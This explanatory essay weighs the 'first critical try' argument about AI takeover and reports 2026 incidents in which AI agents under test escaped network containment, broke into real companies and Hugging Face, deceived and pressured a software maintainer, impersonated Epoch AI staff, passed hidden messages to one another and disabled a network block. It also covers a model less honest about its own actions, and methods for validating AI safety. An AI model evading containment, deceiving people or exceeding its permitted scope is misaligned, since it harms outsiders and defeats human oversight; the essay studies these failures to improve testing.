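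### The first critical try

The best-known version of this argument for AI is that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means giving an AI system goals and tendencies that are acceptable to its developers and the rest of humanity. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into a time before any system could kill everyone and a time after.

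1. Some AI system, or group of systems, will at some point be able to kill or permanently disempower humanity if it tries.
2. If its alignment turns out to be faulty at that point, nobody will be able to correct it.
3. All the safer tests that developers can run beforehand differ from that situation in ways that matter.

Alignment therefore has to work the first time, under conditions in which nobody has been able to test it. The supplement gives this as a reason not to build such systems with current knowledge.

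Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that having only one try isn't by itself a reason to expect disaster. Drinking from a bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, and the drinker wouldn't survive to learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. The argument for expecting disaster therefore needs some reason to think that alignment is fairly likely to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares have such reasons, but those reasons are separate from the point about having one try.

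### Whether any system will be able to take over

Carlsmith calls the ability in the first premise a decisive strategic advantage, and distinguishes four ways in which AI systems could have it.

| Who could disempower humanity | What would have to happen | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI agent by itself | That agent tries | Keep everyone else strong enough to stop any single agent |
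| Several agents together | They all try, and they coordinate | Depend less on AI agents to restrain one another, and stop them from coordinating |
| Several agents acting separately in a short period | They all seek power at around the same time | Harder, because preventing coordination isn't enough |
| Several agents acting separately over a long period | They all seek power at some point in that period | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

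People who expect abilities to spread gradually over many systems think the first row will never apply. Carlsmith thinks this outcome is possible and worth working towards, but not certain. But people may need powerful AI agents to restrain a powerful AI agent, for instance by defending computers against an AI hacker, and the restraining agents could then overpower humanity if they all joined in. He thinks some group of agents will probably be in this position eventually if development continues unabated, though people might still be able to deny them the unmonitored channels they would need to coordinate.

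The last two rows depend on timing. If one agent escapes from its developer and a second escapes six months later, people may have dealt with the first by then, but they may not have if the gap is only a few days. Agents could act at about the same time without communicating, because a war, a natural disaster or the first agent's escape attempt could give several of them a good opportunity at once.

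The supplement replies that a plan to have AI systems police one another also gets only one try. Yudkowsky has also argued that superintelligent systems would do better by making a deal among themselves than by each protecting people from the others.

Spreading power among several systems has to work the first time it matters, but it can still reduce the risk, depending on how independent the systems are. Suppose a takeover requires five agents to all have bad goals, and each has a 20% chance of having them. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five have bad goals is about 0.03%. If the agents share a flaw from the same training method, it may be close to 20%. Five companies that train similar models on similar data would fall somewhere in between, but nobody knows where.

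### Whether the failure would be final

A system can be misaligned without trying to take over. It might cheat on its tasks, or misunderstand what its users want in an unusual situation. Developers can correct such failures even in a very capable system, as long as it doesn't resist. The second premise therefore depends on how likely a faulty system is to seek power and resist correction. Alex Mallen's judgement that current models don't game their tasks to serve a longer-term goal is relevant, but it doesn't cover future models.

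A failure can also become permanent by accident. Engineers lost the Viking 1 lander because one error happened to damage the mechanism for correcting errors. An AI system that helps to train, monitor and repair its successors is part of the mechanism for correcting them, so a fault in it could have the same effect even if no system attempted a takeover.

Some critics respond that an AI system may also get only one try at a takeover. If it tries too early, people will probably stop it and study what happened. Carlsmith likewise expects that people could learn from catching AI systems in the attempt. Failed attempts would be useful but biased evidence, because a system that judges its chances well will wait until it can succeed. Most failures will therefore come from systems that judge their chances badly.

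There may also be more than one critical try. Carlsmith notes that people won't necessarily know when the first one is happening, and that after surviving it they might build a still more powerful system. If each try has an independent 1% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving 100 of them is only 37%. To stay safe indefinitely, people have to reduce the risk fast enough from each try to the next. If the risk is 1% on the first try and 1%/*k* on the *k*th, the sum of the risks grows without limit, so disaster is eventually certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of disaster in the first million tries is only about 13%. If the risk falls as 1%/*k*² instead, the total risk over all tries stays below 2%. Surviving the first try doesn't guarantee surviving later ones, though it could give people valuable experience for the second.

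### Whether safer tests carry over

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. The supplement compares testing an AI system to deciding whether a co-worker called Bob should be dictator of your country. If you first made Bob mock dictator of your town, his neighbours would be watching and could still throw him out, so he wouldn't face the same choice as he would in command of the army. Similarly, an AI system that developers can safely test has no realistic option of killing everyone, so it doesn't face the same choice as a later system that does have that option.

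Developers could try to get around this by making a weaker system believe it has such an option. The supplement argues that a system they can fool is less capable than the one they worry about, and that being told about a weapon is different from having built one and understanding it in detail. Developers could also read the system's internal states and predict what it would do with real power. But they would need a theory of how its mind works that remains true as the system becomes far more capable, and nobody can test in advance whether it will.

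The supplement uses Newtonian mechanics to warn that even a good theory can fail under new conditions. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for centuries, but it would still fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only advance signs of this were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

Carlsmith's counterexample is the moon landing, a complicated task that people got right on the first try after learning enough in similar but less dangerous situations. Whether the lessons of earlier tests carry over depends on how much changes between the test and the real case. At 11 kilometres a second, about the speed of a rocket to the moon, relativity changes an object's momentum by less than one part in a billion, compared with 15% at half the speed of light. The engineers of the moon landing knew how much would change because they had the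 theory of relativity. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate how far their current results can be trusted.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objects that people can learn a great deal about alignment from experiments and trial and error before the critical try, as they do in ordinary research and development. He thinks Yudkowsky often slides from saying that people have to get alignment right the first time to saying that they can't learn anything beforehand. Sam Marks, who also works on alignment, adds that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to study and correct the deception.

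Yudkowsky answers that he never claimed people would learn nothing. NASA learned a lot from its earlier probes, and Mars Observer would surely have failed sooner without that knowledge, but it still failed. He thinks people won't have learned enough about AI either, because the step from today's systems to a superintelligence is much bigger than the step from a test chamber to space, and because researchers understand the inside of an AI model far less well than NASA understood valves and propellant.

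The analogy with space probes and wars is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the mere possibility of experiments refutes the argument, but it doesn't show that the experiments will teach too little. Lost probes and lost wars show that careful people can fail at something they have only one chance to do. They don't give the probability of failure for AI. Estimating that would require knowing how much of what is learned from weaker systems applies to stronger ones, which an analogy can't establish.

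### Karnofsky's four problems

Karnofsky wishes AI safety research were like car safety research, where engineers crash test cars and try new ones on quiet streets. If something goes wrong after that, the worst case is typically a handful of accidents and a recall. He thinks AI safety research may not work this way, and he lists four reasons why a good test result could fail to carry over.

He names the first problem after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who for years appeared unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. If developers change how they train a model and then see less deception, the model may have become more honest or just better at not getting caught. This makes failures hard to notice, especially if models recognise tests.

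In the second, which refers to King Lear, a system really behaves well while people have power over it, but stops once it has power over them. Karnofsky compares this to Volkswagen's cars, whose engines controlled their emissions in the laboratory but released up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. He guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on real roads and examining the device responsible. The equivalent road test for an AI system would give it a real opportunity to disempower humanity, so nobody should run it. The equivalent of examining the device would require a much better understanding of what goes on inside models.

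The third problem is that researchers may have to work with systems too weak to show the behaviour they want to study, like learning human medicine from mice. Karnofsky thought that the AI systems of the time showed little sign of deceiving their supervisors, and he wanted researchers to train some that did. He expected the problem to be temporary, and it has already become smaller. This makes Christiano's and Marks's position look better, because researchers can now practise on real cases of deception, such as the made-up records that OpenAI's auditors found, while people can still correct them.

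The fourth problem, which Karnofsky likens to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials, concerns systems with abilities far beyond people's. They might coordinate so well that using one to supervise another is hopeless, or arrange their internal states to mislead anyone who reads them. The existence of deceptive models today does little to reduce this problem. Karnofsky doesn't think anyone should be very confident that it will or won't arise.

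### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of the dispute is conceptual. Carlsmith is clearly right that people can have only one try at the dangerous case and still learn from earlier cases, and Yudkowsky accepts this. Having one try also doesn't make a task hard. When Germany invaded France in 1940, each side had one chance to win, and Germany did.

People can also partly choose how many tries they get. Suppose astronomers see an asteroid coming ten years in advance. If engineers send a spacecraft to deflect it and miss, they may have time to send another. If they build a shield close to Earth instead, they won't find out whether it works until the asteroid arrives. Similarly, an AI developer could pause when its systems are able to cause serious trouble but not to defeat humanity, and learn from their failures before going on. To do this, it would have to know roughly how capable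 a system must be to defeat humanity, and its competitors would have to pause as well.

The remaining disagreements are about facts, such as how quickly abilities will spread from the leading system to others, how often faulty training produces a system that seeks power, and how much of what works on one generation of models works on the next. Researchers can observe the spread of abilities as it happens. They can begin to study how often faulty training leads to power-seeking by varying how they train models, at least for models that can't do much damage.

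The third can also be studied by experiment, but only with a few trials. A developer could apply the same safety method to each new generation of models and record whether it still works. If it worked for ten generations in a row, the developer could be 95% confident only that the chance of failure at the next step is below about 26%, even if these were independent trials of the same kind. The step to a system that could take over may also be unlike the ten before it. In Weinberg's terms, what happens at that step is a trans-scientific question, at least until someone has a theory good enough to replace the missing trials.

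Many small steps still teach people more than one big step, and they make it more likely that a problem will show its first signs while it is small. But the experiments at each step also have to be survivable, including for people who never agreed to take part. In 2026, AI agents broke out of several tests and into the systems of real organisations.

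## Harm done to outsiders by tests of AI agents

An AI agent with tools can act on the world during a test, so the test can hurt people who don't know about it. Evaluators can prevent this by cutting the agent off from the internet, but then the test may not show what the agent would do with access to real websites and people. If they leave the agent connected, anyone online may become part of an experiment they never agreed to join.

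### The dispute over testing GPT-4

The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023 to see whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The model couldn't do so effectively, but in one exercise supervised by researchers, it got a freelance worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker apparently didn't know that this was a test.

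Some people who worry about AI takeover objected that such tests are dangerous, because a model that can escape might do so while researchers are encouraging it to try. A common reply was that OpenAI was about to release the model to the public anyway, with much less supervision.

Who is right depends on the details of the test. Write *t* for the expected harm from the test, *R* for the expected harm from releasing the model untested, and *q* for the share of *R* that the test enables the developer to prevent. Testing first does less harm overall if

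*t* < *qR*

For GPT-4, *t* was tiny, because the model was too weak to escape. But *q* would also be close to zero if the developer planned to release the model whatever the result.

The 2023 reply is weaker for some of the 2026 tests. Evaluators gave agents more freedom than customers get, so releasing the agents wouldn't have brought all the same risks. Also, two of the models that broke into real systems, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, were internal research models that the companies didn't plan to release.

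### Internet access by design

*Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (Robinson, 2026) warns against treating the incidents of summer 2026 as a single kind of escape. Some evaluators gave agents internet access on purpose, others did so by mistake, and at OpenAI the agents broke through the barrier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, deliberately gave AI agents open internet access while testing their hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs across seven models, which compared two simulated networks for measuring this ability. AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

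In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

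Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The usual margins of error don't apply to these rates, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The set-up probably raised the rates too. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going outside its scope. But some agents went outside the scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

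If the internet had been off, the agent would have had no maintainer to deceive, and AISI might have missed this behaviour. AISI says it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. This is a good reason to make tests realistic, but it doesn't justify giving agents open access to everything. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, suggests environments in which evaluators can observe an agent's attempts to get out and stop them before they affect anyone. However, a blocked attempt shows only the first step, whereas AISI learned how far the agent would go because a real person kept saying no to it.

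### Internet access by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident in July led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model tries to break into a fictional organisation's systems and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that provided the test environments.

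Six runs, about one in 23,500, led to break-ins at three organisations. In four of them, the model attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the test's fictional company, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its engineers typically check invented names against real companies and websites. In another run, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and then used stolen credentials to get further into the systems of a security company it hadn't known about.

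One break-in per 23,500 runs is a low rate, but tests for rare failures need many runs. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes three million trials. With the same fault in the environment, about 128 of those trials would break into somebody's systems.

In these incidents the models mostly mistook the real world for a test, and may have behaved worse as a result. Evaluators usually worry instead that a model will recognise a test and behave too well. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That is reasonable for the runs in which the model stayed mistaken, but less convincing for the four runs with Claude Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on, in two cases after reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. The internal research model stopped when it concluded that its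 target was real, but it had already broken in.

Other Irregular customers had this problem too. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test. According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), the break-ins happened in May during an evaluation by Irregular but became public only in September. CyberScoop dates a similar incident involving OpenAI to 29 July, two days after Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. If that date is right, Anthropic's warning came too late to protect outsiders from OpenAI's test.

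A commentary in SC Media says that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same issue in one evaluation scenario, and has since corrected it. The commentary proposes that evaluators record the environment, network settings and safeguards used in every run. They could then notify every customer whose runs used a faulty set-up, even if someone else's test revealed the fault.

### Containment that failed

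The OpenAI test that prompted Anthropic's review also measured hacking ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, apparently to find information that would help them solve or bypass the test.

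METR (2026) investigated the attack and found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent over 70,000 messages and files through a shared message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. As in AISI's test, the runs were therefore not independent.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal model that it had trained to be highly persistent. The agents stole cloud credentials. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions and reported no changes to its models, datasets or public spaces. However, the agents also touched four accounts on four other services, according to a commentary in SC Media. Even if nobody lost data, the victim has to spend time investigating an intrusion of this size.

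In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. No court has decided whether OpenAI was negligent or misled anyone, but if the state's figure is right, the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated accident.

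### An impossible task and a real website

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. The other tests measured hacking ability, but this one measured the agents' tendencies, with the model's built-in protections on. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the company told agents based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had not agreed to this and hasn't independently confirmed which model was involved.

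On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' login details and evaluation logs. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 36,411 requests to a bait address Epoch had set up, along with 487 messages, some in the names of real Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs found out by reading the agents' transcripts and alerted Epoch the next morning.

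The two organisations moved the tests to a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents recognised it as a copy and reached the real one. Trajectory Labs blocked one route after another, but the agents found others, including one through an outside company's web-reading service. This is a concern for evaluators who hope to replace the open internet with copies, because an agent that recognises a copy may not treat it like the original.

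Epoch agreed to further tests from 26 October, knowing the agents would have internet access. The agents sent its site more than 65,000 further requests and impersonated people again. In later tests without a network, agents tried to switch off a fake control that appeared to block the connection, and succeeded in all three complete runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) states that nobody accessed private data.

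These results are a poor estimate of how often agents misbehave in normal use, because the task was impossible and came with an order never to give up. They are better evidence that instructions and simple network blocks can fail to keep a persistent agent away from a target.

### Who noticed, and what people learned

People can learn from an error only if somebody notices it.

| Test | First to notice the activity | How soon |
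|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated networks | AISI's security team | Within about three days of its start |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest case |
| OpenAI's hacking test | Hugging Face | Days before OpenAI disclosed its part |
| Trajectory Labs' impossible task | Epoch | While the agents were on its site |

In the last two cases, the target noticed first. AISI's team noticed through general security monitoring, since nobody had built monitoring for that test, and then ended all the runs within an hour. In Anthropic's case, the two organisations it had reached by the time it published its findings hadn't noticed the break-ins. They might never have known about them if Hugging Face hadn't detected a separate attack by another company's agents.

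SiliconANGLE reports that in June, before the Hugging Face attack, a moderator of a small wiki found messages that OpenAI's agents were leaving for one another and began deleting them. The agents responded by making backup pages. OpenAI staff began visiting the site after the activity stopped. The moderator had early evidence that agents were communicating in unapproved places, but no obvious way of knowing what it meant.

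The incidents produced useful knowledge and corrections. AISI is restricting network access, watching tests as they run, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It is also searching its past tests for similar unnoticed behaviour. OpenAI has limited network access in its tests and arranged for staff to get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem. Lewis Silkin's *Houdini, meet AI agents* (2026) adds that OpenAI told the software's vendor about the previously unknown flaw, so the attack may have made other users of that software safer.

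How much people outside a company can learn about an incident depends on what the company shares. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident reports leave out records such as an agent's written reasoning and browsing history, which investigators may need to find the cause. In an unusual step, OpenAI gave METR and its partner Redwood Research more than a thousand unredacted transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed other incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

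California's lawsuit could lead companies to disclose either more or less about such incidents. The state draws on OpenAI's disclosures, which gives companies a reason to disclose less. But it also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation, so withholding information carries legal risks too. In September, OpenAI published a framework under which it would lean toward disclosing such incidents, even when their significance is uncertain.

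### What the incidents cost testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. On 31 August it reported halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. AISI stopped related evaluations and shut off internal access to the most capable models. Trajectory Labs suspended all its misalignment tests on 2 November, until it could assess the risks and add safeguards.

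In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. After an agent got around network restrictions on 20 September, the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models.

Outsiders are safer if testing stops while evaluators repair a faulty environment. But if the developer still releases models on schedule, people will encounter models whose abilities are less well understood. In the formula above, the pause removes *t* but also gives up *qR*. Pausing tests is therefore much easier to defend if the developer also delays release.

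Safer tests also take more work to run. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Evaluators used to consider these tests harmless, and isolating them adds work when there are already too few long, realistic tasks.

### Consent, approval and reversibility

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets rules for real-world tests of high-risk AI systems in areas such as hiring, credit and law enforcement. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A test of a general agent's hacking ability would mostly fall outside Article 60, but the article's conditions are a useful standard for comparison.

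The developer must get a public authority to approve its test plan, though the authority's silence for 30 days can count as approval. The test may last up to six months and may be extended once. In general, participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test until it has done so.

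These conditions suit an experiment with known participants, such as job applicants whose applications an AI system ranks. But an agent on the open internet chooses whom to contact during the test. Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one of them, and nobody could have asked all their owners for permission beforehand.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposes a broader set of sixteen conditions in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He treats introducing a new technology as an experiment on society, since people learn some of its effects only by using it. His conditions include that there is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, that risks are contained as far as reasonably possible, and that the technology is scaled up gradually. Because a technology can affect too many people for each to have a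 veto, he also wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment. The people affected should still know about it, have some influence on it and be able to withdraw. Harm should be reversible or, if that is impossible, compensated.

An agent test can meet many more of these conditions if evaluators restrict it to targets whose owners have agreed.

| Condition | Open to the whole internet | Restricted to owners who agreed |
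|---|---|---|
| Approval by a public body | Possible | Possible |
| Monitoring and the power to stop | Possible, but harm may come first | Possible |
| Informed consent | Impossible to get from everyone | Possible for owners, harder for their users |
| Withdrawal | Only for people who learn of the test | Possible |
| Reversible harm or compensation | Uncertain, since some victims may stay unknown | Easier, with backups and decoy data |

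Approval alone doesn't make an open test acceptable. AISI is part of a government, and its agents still tried to deceive people who had no say in the test. Testers can also reverse only some of the harm. GitHub, which hosted the software project, worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind, but nobody can undo the copying of a company's data.

Whether evaluators have another reasonable way to learn the same thing depends on the question. To find out whether an agent can break into a certain kind of system, they can build one. Diario TI reports a proposal to start with simulated networks and then move to monitored environments with authorised targets and decoy data. Evaluators would use outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a fixed list of targets and human approval for any action that changes something. Someone other than the test's designers would also have the authority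 to stop it. This procedure would have allowed the later tests, which Epoch consented to, but not the first one.

Even with consent, evaluators have to make sure that the agent stays within the systems the consent covers. Epoch could agree to attacks on its own website, but not on behalf of the web-reading service that an agent had used to reach it.

It is harder to get consent for a test of how an agent treats strangers, because a software maintainer who knows the next contributor is an AI agent under test is less easily deceived. Companies face a similar problem when they send fake phishing emails to their own staff, who may know that such exercises happen but not when. Volunteers who maintain software could agree to receive a test at some point in the year and learn afterwards which messages came from an agent. They would be a little more suspicious than usual, so the test might underestimate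 how often the deception works, but it would still show whether the agent tries to deceive people.

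## How evaluators combine partial evidence before and after release

Even if evaluators can't test an office assistant on a random sample of next year's work, or run three million trials without endangering outsiders, they can still learn about it in other ways. Each method substitutes an assumption for something a representative test would have shown. The assumption is easier to defend, though not always easy to check.

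| Method | What it stands in for | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded use | A random sample of future tasks | People will bring similar tasks and react to the new model as they did to the old one |
| Staged release | Enough trials before release | People notice early failures and can recover from them |
| Restricted use | An agreed population of tasks | The restriction holds |
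| Independent backup | Direct evidence that failures are very rare | Faults in the backup are unrelated to failures of the main system |
| Formal proof | Trials of one specific property | Someone has written down the right property |
| Safety case | A single decisive test | Its authors have thought of every serious danger |
| Outside evaluators | Trust in the developer's own account | The evaluators see enough and are free to report it |

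### Replaying recorded use

Developers can predict how often a new model will fail after release by having it respond to past conversations. If they draw the conversations at random, the model's failure rate on them is the forecast.

The developer can check that forecast after release. Suppose a new model fails in 20 of 50,000 replayed conversations, or 4 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 6.2. A random sample of 50,000 real conversations then contains 60 failures. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about three, perhaps because people started asking the new model for harder things. If the developer recorded such forecasts for five releases and published the outcomes, everyone could judge roughly how far to trust the sixth.

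OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a replay with a narrower purpose. During limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access to it. The company built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones.

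This shows that the safeguards would stop many of the old failures if they happened again, but not how often new kinds of failure will occur, because the developer chose cases it already knew about. A replay that ends when the monitor steps in also can't show whether the agent would have looked for another way round. OpenAI also found that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production. Evaluators can therefore use such tests to predict whether a change will make a model safer, but a decision to release the model also depends on how large the remaining risk is.

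### How fast a staged release can grow

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, and each step depends on the results of the one before. Real use then provides the trials that nobody could run before release. To decide how large each step may be, a developer can start from a 1993 result by Littlewood and Strigini. They found that a system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again before it fails.

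The result follows from Bayes' rule if the evaluator starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After *n* tasks without a failure, the chance that the next *m* tasks also contain none is about

*n* / (*n* + *m*)

which is one half when *m* equals *n*. Suppose the assistant has done 1,000 tasks without leaking a file, and the developer makes each stage as large as all the experience so far.

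| Stage | Tasks in this stage | Total tasks afterwards | Chance of no leak up to this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 25% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 512,000 | about 1 million | 0.1% |
| 20 | 524 million | about 1 billion | 0.0001% |

The developer should therefore expect a leak at some point, but not many. If all the earlier stages were clean, the next stage should produce about one leak on average, and the developer can then stop and repair the fault. Going straight from 1,000 tasks to a billion would lead to about a million leaks on average if nobody intervened.

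Smaller stages don't improve the odds of reaching a billion tasks without a leak. If each stage adds only about 5% to the total, each has a 95% chance of having no leaks, but the rollout takes 270 stages, and the chance that none of them has a leak is again one in a million. Stages only limit how many failures happen before people can react. This helps with wrong dates and even most leaks, but not if a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable.

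The one-in-a-million figure depends heavily on the starting assumption. An evaluator might instead assume that each tenfold range of failure rates, from one in a trillion up to one, is equally likely. The assistant then has about a 97% chance of getting through another 1,000 tasks and about a 31% chance of getting to a billion. A record of 1,000 clean tasks can't settle which assumption is better. An evaluator who prefers the second needs another reason to think the failure is rare, such as an understanding of what would have to go wrong for it to happen. Without such a reason, the even chance is a sensible, cautious rule.

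Staged release also depends on people noticing failures. If staff notice only one leak in ten, then after an apparently clean record they should expect ten leaks in the next stage instead of one. Later users also have to be similar to early ones, but early customers are often more careful or more expert.

This reasoning no longer holds once the developer updates the model, at least under Littlewood's strict rule that engineers should treat a repaired program as a new one. If the update comes after 8,000 clean tasks, the next stage of 8,000 does not double the record, because the new version starts with none. The developer can recover some of the evidence by replaying the recorded tasks with the new version, but only to the extent that a replay resembles real use.

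### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's general release, OpenAI concluded that the model might have reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against severe harm before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), many Astra workloads then had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. In early September it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT users access within days.

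OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the general sequence as research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each advance. In research, the models work in closed environments without live internet access, so a clean record there is weak evidence about any failure that requires the internet. In internal deployment, employees use the models for practical work, but there are few employees compared with ChatGPT's users. If staff had given a model a million tasks without a certain failure, and customers then gave it 100 million in the first week, Littlewood's rule would give a 1% chance of a week without that failure. The safety reviews therefore have to rely on other evidence as well as the record so far.

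A model's good record may not carry over to its next version. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes her explanation and welcomes the decision not to release the model. OpenAI found the regression because it tested the new version separately. If it had relied on customers' experience with GPT-6 Astra, it might have found the problem only after release.

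### Restricting what the system may do

The employer can make validation easier by limiting the assistant to fewer kinds of task. If it may only write letters, she can draw test items from the office's own letters, and she doesn't need to know how well it does accounts. This limit gives her a population of tasks to sample from, but it also makes the assistant less useful.

Someone then has to make sure the restriction holds, because staff may paste a table of figures into a letter and ask the assistant to check it, or an agent may use a tool nobody meant it to have. OpenAI now trains its most capable models on computers cut off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to get out. Their failure to escape is useful evidence, but they made a limited number of attempts, and a more capable model might find a way out that they missed.

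Restrictions can still greatly reduce a risk. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran in the set-up used for ChatGPT. Whether that is enough depends on the original failure rate and the number of uses. A fall from one in 100 to one in 10,000 would still leave 100,000 failures in a billion uses.

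### Adding a simple backup

Littlewood describes an arrangement that can support a much stronger claim than testing alone, in which a much simpler backup takes over if a complicated main system fails. The safety system at Sizewell B, for example, combined a main part based on 100,000 lines of code with a hard-wired backup.

Suppose tests show that the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the backup has no faults at all. To be cautious, they assume that if the backup does have a fault, it will fail whenever the main system does. The safety system as a whole then fails only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect:

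10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

To show by direct testing, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The tests of the main system here take only about 30,000 trials.

The multiplication assumes that the main system is no more likely to fail when the backup is imperfect. If the same rushed team built both, the main system may be less reliable when the backup is imperfect. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 in that case. The combined rate is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or one in 100,000. In the worst case, the main system fails only when the backup is imperfect, and the combined rate is one in 10,000, the same as for the main system alone.

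Littlewood finds this assumption more plausible than the idea that two complicated programs fail independently. Experiments have contradicted that idea. Programs tend to fail on the same inputs, partly because designers make similar mistakes and partly because some inputs are hard for any program. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on 1% of the hard inputs and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000. If the programs fail independently within the hard inputs, they both fail on one input in a million. That is 100 times the rate of one in 100 million expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

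The one-in-a-million figure for the system with a backup is also an average over two very different possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the backup is perfect and the safety system never fails, and a 1% chance that the system fails once in 10,000 demands. Over a million demands, the employer should expect either no failures or about 100. If every office uses the same backup, either all of their systems will never fail or all of them will have the higher failure rate.

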